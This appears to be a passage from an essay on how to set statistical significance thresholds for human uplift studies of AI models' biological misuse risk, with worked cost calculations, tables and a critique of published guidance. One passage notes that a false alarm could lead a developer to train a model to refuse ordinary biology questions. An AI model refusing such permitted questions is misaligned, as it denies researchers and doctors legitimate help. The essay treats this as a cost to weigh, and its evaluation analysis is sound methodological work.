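Jerzy Neyman, who helped develop the standard theory of statistical testing, wrote in 1957 that the significance level (alpha) should depend on the circumstances of each problem (quoted in Lakens, 2019). If researchers know how much harm a false positive and a false negative would each do, they can find the best threshold with a short calculation.

Suppose the model gives either no uplift or a stated amount, and let *D* be that amount measured in standard errors. The analyst raises an alarm if the observed gap exceeds *z* standard errors. Raising *z* slightly prevents a few false alarms but causes a few more misses. The expected loss is lowest at the *z* where the expected loss avoided through fewer false alarms equals the expected loss added by more misses.

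On the normal curve, a gap of exactly *z* standard errors is exp(*zD* − *D*²/2) times as likely with the stated uplift as with none. The changes cancel when this ratio equals

*R* = (probability of no uplift × cost of a false alarm) / (probability of uplift × cost of a miss).

Taking logarithms and solving for *z* gives the cheapest threshold:

*z*\* = *D*/2 + ln(*R*)/*D*.

If *R* is 1, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies halfway between no uplift and the stated uplift. The threshold falls as a miss becomes more serious and rises as a false alarm does.

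With 25 people per group and an uplift of *d* = 0.5, *D* is 0.5 / 0.283 ≈ 1.77. The table shows how bad someone would have to consider one kind of mistake relative to the other for each alpha to be the best choice, if uplift and no uplift were equally likely beforehand.

| Alpha | Chance of missing the uplift | Cheapest choice if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1% | a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm |
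| 0.19 | 19% | the two cost the same |
| 0.05 | 45% | a false alarm costs about 4 times as much as a miss |
| 0.005 | 79% | a false alarm costs about 20 times as much |
| 0.001 | 91% | a false alarm costs about 49 times as much |

The last row, where a false alarm is 49 times as bad as a miss, matches the threshold that OpenAI probably used for each of its tests of GPT-4. But its researchers warned that misses might be much worse than false alarms. They got the strict threshold from the Bonferroni correction, which doesn't consider how bad a miss would be.

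With the alpha of 0.66 in the first row, the analyst raises an alarm about two-thirds of harmless models and clears a model only if the people who used it scored at least 0.24 points *worse* than the control group. The formula produces this absurd-looking rule because 25 people per group provide too little information to justify taking a serious risk.

A small study with the conventional threshold can be worse than no study if the developer would otherwise have held back every model. Suppose that half of the models are harmless, and count a false alarm as a loss of one unit and a miss as a loss of ten. Holding back every model without a study gives an average loss of 0.5 units per model. Running the study with an alpha of 0.05 raises that to about 2.3 units. Even the best possible threshold only lowers it to 0.4.

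More participants make reasonable thresholds possible. The next table gives the cheapest alpha for the same uplift, again with even odds beforehand.

| People per group | Equal costs | Miss costs 10 times as much | Miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 150 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

With about 150 people per group, the usual 0.05 threshold is right for someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. For someone who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad, 0.05 is right with about 260 people per group. A hundredfold disagreement about the harm of a miss therefore changes the necessary sample by a factor of less than two, so people who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be might still agree on roughly how large a study should be.

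#### A tool for justifying alpha

Lakens and Maier (2025), in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, provide software that does this kind of calculation. Their main example is a two-sided test with 64 people per group and an effect of *d* = 0.5, which has 80% power at an alpha of 0.05. If researchers ran 2,000 such studies and the effect was real in half of them, they would get 50 false positives and miss 200 real effects. Raising alpha to 0.10 would give 100 false positives and 122 misses, reducing the total number of errors from 250 to 222.

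The usual combination of a 0.05 alpha and 80% power comes from Cohen and implies that a false positive is four times as serious as a miss. Researchers who hold that view can get two different answers from the software. Balancing the errors, so that a false positive is a quarter as likely as a miss, gives an alpha of about 0.05 again, while minimising the total cost gives 0.033. Both calculations treat a false positive as the worse mistake, so neither suits an uplift study whose researchers think a miss is worse.

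The best alpha also depends on how likely an effect was before the study. In the same example, if a real effect is four times as likely as no effect and the two errors are equally bad, the best alpha is about 0.25. An effect might be that likely for a model that already does very well on written biology tests.

If dangerous uplift is ten times less likely than no uplift, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and *R* is 1. The best alpha with 25 people per group is then 0.19, the same as when the odds are even and the two mistakes are equally bad. A developer who expects little uplift can therefore defend a stricter threshold, but should have to say where that expectation comes from.

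Maier and Lakens acknowledge in the primer that the software accompanies that costs and prior probabilities are hard to specify. They are especially hard to specify for catastrophic misuse, since a missed uplift leads to disaster only if somebody tries to use the model for an attack and succeeds because of it. The formula also considers only the two possibilities in the calculation. A threshold chosen for an uplift of 0.5 will miss an uplift of 0.2 more often than an uplift of 0.5.

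Even a rough estimate of the costs would be better than an alpha that nobody has justified. If the true cost ratio is unknown but almost certainly favours caution, then an alpha of 0.001 is wrong under any plausible estimate.

#### The same rule in Jeffrey's terms

The cost calculation also shows how a reader could use the probability that Jeffrey wanted scientists to report. In the worked example from the beginning, the group with the model scored 0.4 standard deviations higher, with a p-value of 0.079. That gap is about 2.6 times as likely if the true uplift is 0.5 standard deviations as if it is zero. A reader can therefore multiply the odds they gave an uplift of 0.5 over zero before the study by 2.6 to get the odds after it.

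Holding the model back minimizes expected cost when the probability of uplift exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. With equal costs, this threshold is 50%. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

| Probability of uplift beforehand | Probability after the study | Hold back if costs are equal? | Hold back if a miss costs 10 times as much? |
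|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 39% | No | Yes |
| 9% | 20% | No | Yes |
| 1% | 3% | No | No |

The analyst in the example would report "no significant difference" in every row, but someone who started out undecided would still have good reason to think the model probably helps.

A single reported probability can mislead because it depends on the researcher's initial estimate. A developer could start from 1% and report a 3% chance of uplift. If the developer also reported the likelihood ratio of 2.6, readers could apply it to their own initial estimates.

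### Equal error rates and a fivefold effect

For uplift studies, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an alpha of 0.05 and at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Detecting an uplift of *d* = 0.5 at these levels with a one-sided test requires about 87 people per group, compared with the 8, 10 or 25 in many published studies.

An alpha of 0.05 and 95% power give false alarms and misses the same 5% probability. If an effect is as likely as not beforehand, those rates minimise expected harm only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift researchers to reverse the priorities of behavioural science and guard more against misses than false alarms, but their minimum standard sets the same rate for both. They took it from Registered Reports, a format in which journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows the results. Researchers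 in that field have no reason to worry more about misses than false alarms.

An analyst who considered a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm could keep the 87 people per group and raise alpha to about 0.17. The chance of a miss would then fall from 5% to about 1%. The analyst could instead reverse Cohen's convention by using an alpha of 0.20 and 95% power. This needs about 50 people per group, the same as an alpha of 0.05 with 80% power, because swapping the two error rates leaves the sample size unchanged. Reversing the convention could therefore require fewer people than the equal error rates Vaccaro and colleagues propose. Equal rates make more sense if dangerous uplift is unlikely to begin with.

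Their example of the smallest worrying effect is a bigger problem. They suggest planning a study to detect an uplift ratio of at least five, but the largest of the nine ratios in their table of public evaluations is 2.5. The ratio they give for OpenAI's GPT-4 study is 1.15. A researcher who followed the example could plan a study with little chance of detecting any of the effects earlier researchers measured.

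On some scales, a fivefold improvement is impossible. If the control group averages 5 out of 10, a perfect score is only twice as high.

A smaller ratio can also matter a great deal. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. This rises to 33% if a model doubles each group's chance, and to 64% if the model multiplies it by five.

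The required sample size depends heavily on the ratio chosen. If 6.6% of the control group succeeds, as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, a study needs about 47 people per group to detect a fivefold increase with 95% power, and about 440 per group to detect a doubling. Counting only large increases as "worrying" can therefore make a small study look adequate. It also weakens the equivalence tests that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for non-significant results, because a model that quadrupled people's success rate could pass a test with a limit of five.

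Ratios of success rates are unstable when few people succeed without help. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where nobody in the control group succeeds and somebody with the model does, as a sign of a new capability that deserves "the highest level of scrutiny". But if only one person out of 50 succeeds, there is a 50% chance that random assignment put that person in the model group, so a single success could trigger that scrutiny by chance. A difference in success rates, with its confidence interval, would show how little evidence there was.

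Their advice to report raw p-values beside the corrected ones is easier to accept, because readers who disagree about how serious each kind of mistake is can then apply their own thresholds.

### The case for strictness

False alarms also harm people. If a developer delays or restricts a harmless model, researchers and doctors lose a useful tool. The developer may also train the model to refuse ordinary questions about biology, which would inconvenience many more people than would ever misuse the answers. Douglas, who argues for taking the harm from misses seriously, also thinks no one could reasonably ignore the costs of overregulation.

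The number of false alarms depends on how rare dangerous models are. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, ten of which give an uplift of 0.5, with 50 people per group. With an alpha of 0.05, the developer would flag about eight of the ten dangerous models and between four and five harmless ones. With an alpha of 0.20, it would flag between nine and ten dangerous models and 18 harmless ones. The looser threshold therefore causes about nine extra false alarms for each extra dangerous model it catches, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than about nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

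Managers may also start to treat alarms as a formality if most turn out to be false. If they ignored half of all alarms under the looser threshold, they would act on fewer than five of the ten dangerous models, compared with eight under the stricter one if they took every alarm seriously. A threshold that is too sensitive can therefore make people less safe, which makes this a strong objection even for those who don't put developers' profits above public safety.

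A lenient analysis also makes it easier for critics to report results selectively. If one of ten uncorrected tests comes out significant by chance, someone who wants to embarrass the developer can quote that result and leave out the other nine. Developers who expect this may run fewer studies or publish less about them.

These objections are reasons to name the main test in advance and to make an initial finding of uplift easy to check. They don't justify an alpha of 0.001 for a study with 25 people per group.

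### One outcome, chosen in advance

A single preregistered primary outcome makes a correction unnecessary and stops both developers and critics from picking a favourable result afterwards, but whoever chooses the outcome can still influence the result. A developer might choose a task so difficult that almost nobody completes it with or without the model, as happened by accident in Hong and colleagues' trial. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure preregistration service, in which independent experts review the methods before researchers collect data. The reviewers could reject an outcome that was too hard, too easy or only loosely related to the danger.

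Researchers would still measure other outcomes, since uplift might appear somewhere unexpected. They could report these outcomes without correction as leads for another study, much as drug companies do with side effects.

### A sensitive screen and a larger trial

Coles (2019) points out in a guest post on Lakens's blog that cancer screening programmes accept many false positives so that they rarely miss a real case, whereas courts try hard to avoid convicting innocent people. Screening programmes can accept those false positives partly because a positive result leads to another test rather than straight to surgery.

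Uplift researchers could work the same way. They would start with a small study that uses a high alpha, and run a larger trial with new participants and a stricter threshold only if the first result was significant. The table compares some designs for an uplift of *d* = 0.5. The participant numbers are averages over many repetitions, because the second trial doesn't always happen.

| Design | Power | False alarms | People, harmless model | People, dangerous model |
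|---|---|---|---|---|
| One study, 25 per group, alpha 0.05 | 55% | 5% | 50 | 50 |
| 25 per group at 0.20, then 100 per group at 0.05 | 80% | 1% | 90 | 215 |
| 25 per group at 0.50, then 100 per group at 0.05 | 93% | 2.5% | 150 | 242 |
| One study, 100 per group, alpha 0.05 | 97% | 5% | 200 | 200 |

The second design has much higher power than the single small study and a fifth as many false alarms. If most models are harmless, it also uses less than half as many people as the single large study. Using fewer people matters when participants are scarce, and when each may learn something dangerous.

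But the screen has to be very sensitive, because a dangerous model that it misses never reaches the second trial. An alpha of 0.50 in the third design means continuing to the second trial whenever the group with the model scores higher at all. If a miss would be catastrophic and the developer can afford to recruit 200 people, the single large study is the better choice.

An alarm from the first trial protects people only if the developer holds the model back until the second trial ends. A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' takes at least eight weeks, and developers under pressure from competitors may not want to wait.

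Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an even cheaper screen, which would use data from past studies to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests. They would run a human trial only if the predicted uplift was high, or as an occasional check. This is a sensible long-term goal, but nine published ratios from five evaluations, on several different tasks, are too few to support reliable predictions.

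When a developer tests one model after another, an insensitive test delays detection. Bova and colleagues model this delay as the lag between AI systems crossing a dangerous threshold and testers noticing. Suppose every new model from some point on gives an uplift of 0.5. A test with 55% power will, on average, first detect the uplift at about the second of these models. A test with 9% power will first detect it at about the eleventh, by which time the developer may have released ten dangerous models.

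### Who should choose the numbers

A confidence interval or a probability gives readers more information than a verdict, but it leaves the developer free to decide after seeing the result what counts as alarming. The developer could avoid this by writing down a rule first, such as holding the model back if the probability that it at least doubles success exceeds 10%.

Developers are badly placed to choose that 10% alone because they gain from a release and bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set thresholds in advance, with a mandatory review if a model's uplift ratio exceeds them. A regulator would also be biased, since the public may blame it for an attack but will rarely notice a useful model that it delayed. Still, a regulator can explain its choice in public, and people who disagree can challenge it before they know which models it will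 affect.

Rudner thought that scientists should be precise about the value judgements they make rather than pretend to make none, which would not make them more objective. His advice seems right for uplift studies, where it means stating the smallest effect that would be worrying, the two error rates and the reasons for them.

### What official guidance requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models should assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission released it in July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

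The Code defines a standard of "high scientific and technical rigour" for model evaluations. The standard includes internal validity, meaning that the results are as accurate as possible and free from flaws that could undermine them. Developers may demonstrate internal validity by, for example, using "large enough sample sizes" and "measuring statistical significance and statistical power".

These are sensible things to ask for, and mentioning power is useful. But the definition does not specify a minimum sample size, how much power a study needs, the effect size it should be powered to detect, or an alpha. It also does not mention corrections for multiple comparisons. A developer could measure a study's power, find that it was 9%, and argue that it had done what that example describes, although it would struggle to call the sample large enough.

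Fixed error rates would also have drawbacks, because the right rates depend on the stakes and the Code covers many kinds of evaluation. A test of whether a model can answer 10,000 written questions can easily reach 99% power, but a laboratory trial with novices may never reach it. A requirement to *justify* the error rates would suit both.

The Code partly achieves that. The EU's AI Office can ask developers for detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results, and for their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or newer method, so an official could request a missing p-value. The public gets less detail. Developers publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, but these contain "high-level descriptions" of the results and can leave out sensitive details. An outside statistician might therefore be unable to check how much a correction had changed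 the conclusion.

The developer also makes the most important choice, because under the Code each company defines in its own safety framework the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to explain what an uplift experiment had the power to show. The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials of AI do give a significance threshold, 0.005 for novel claims. With 25 people per group, that threshold has the lowest expected loss only for someone who thinks a false alarm is about 20 times as bad as a miss, or that dangerous uplift is very unlikely. An evaluator who adopts it for a biological weapons study should have to defend one of those two beliefs.
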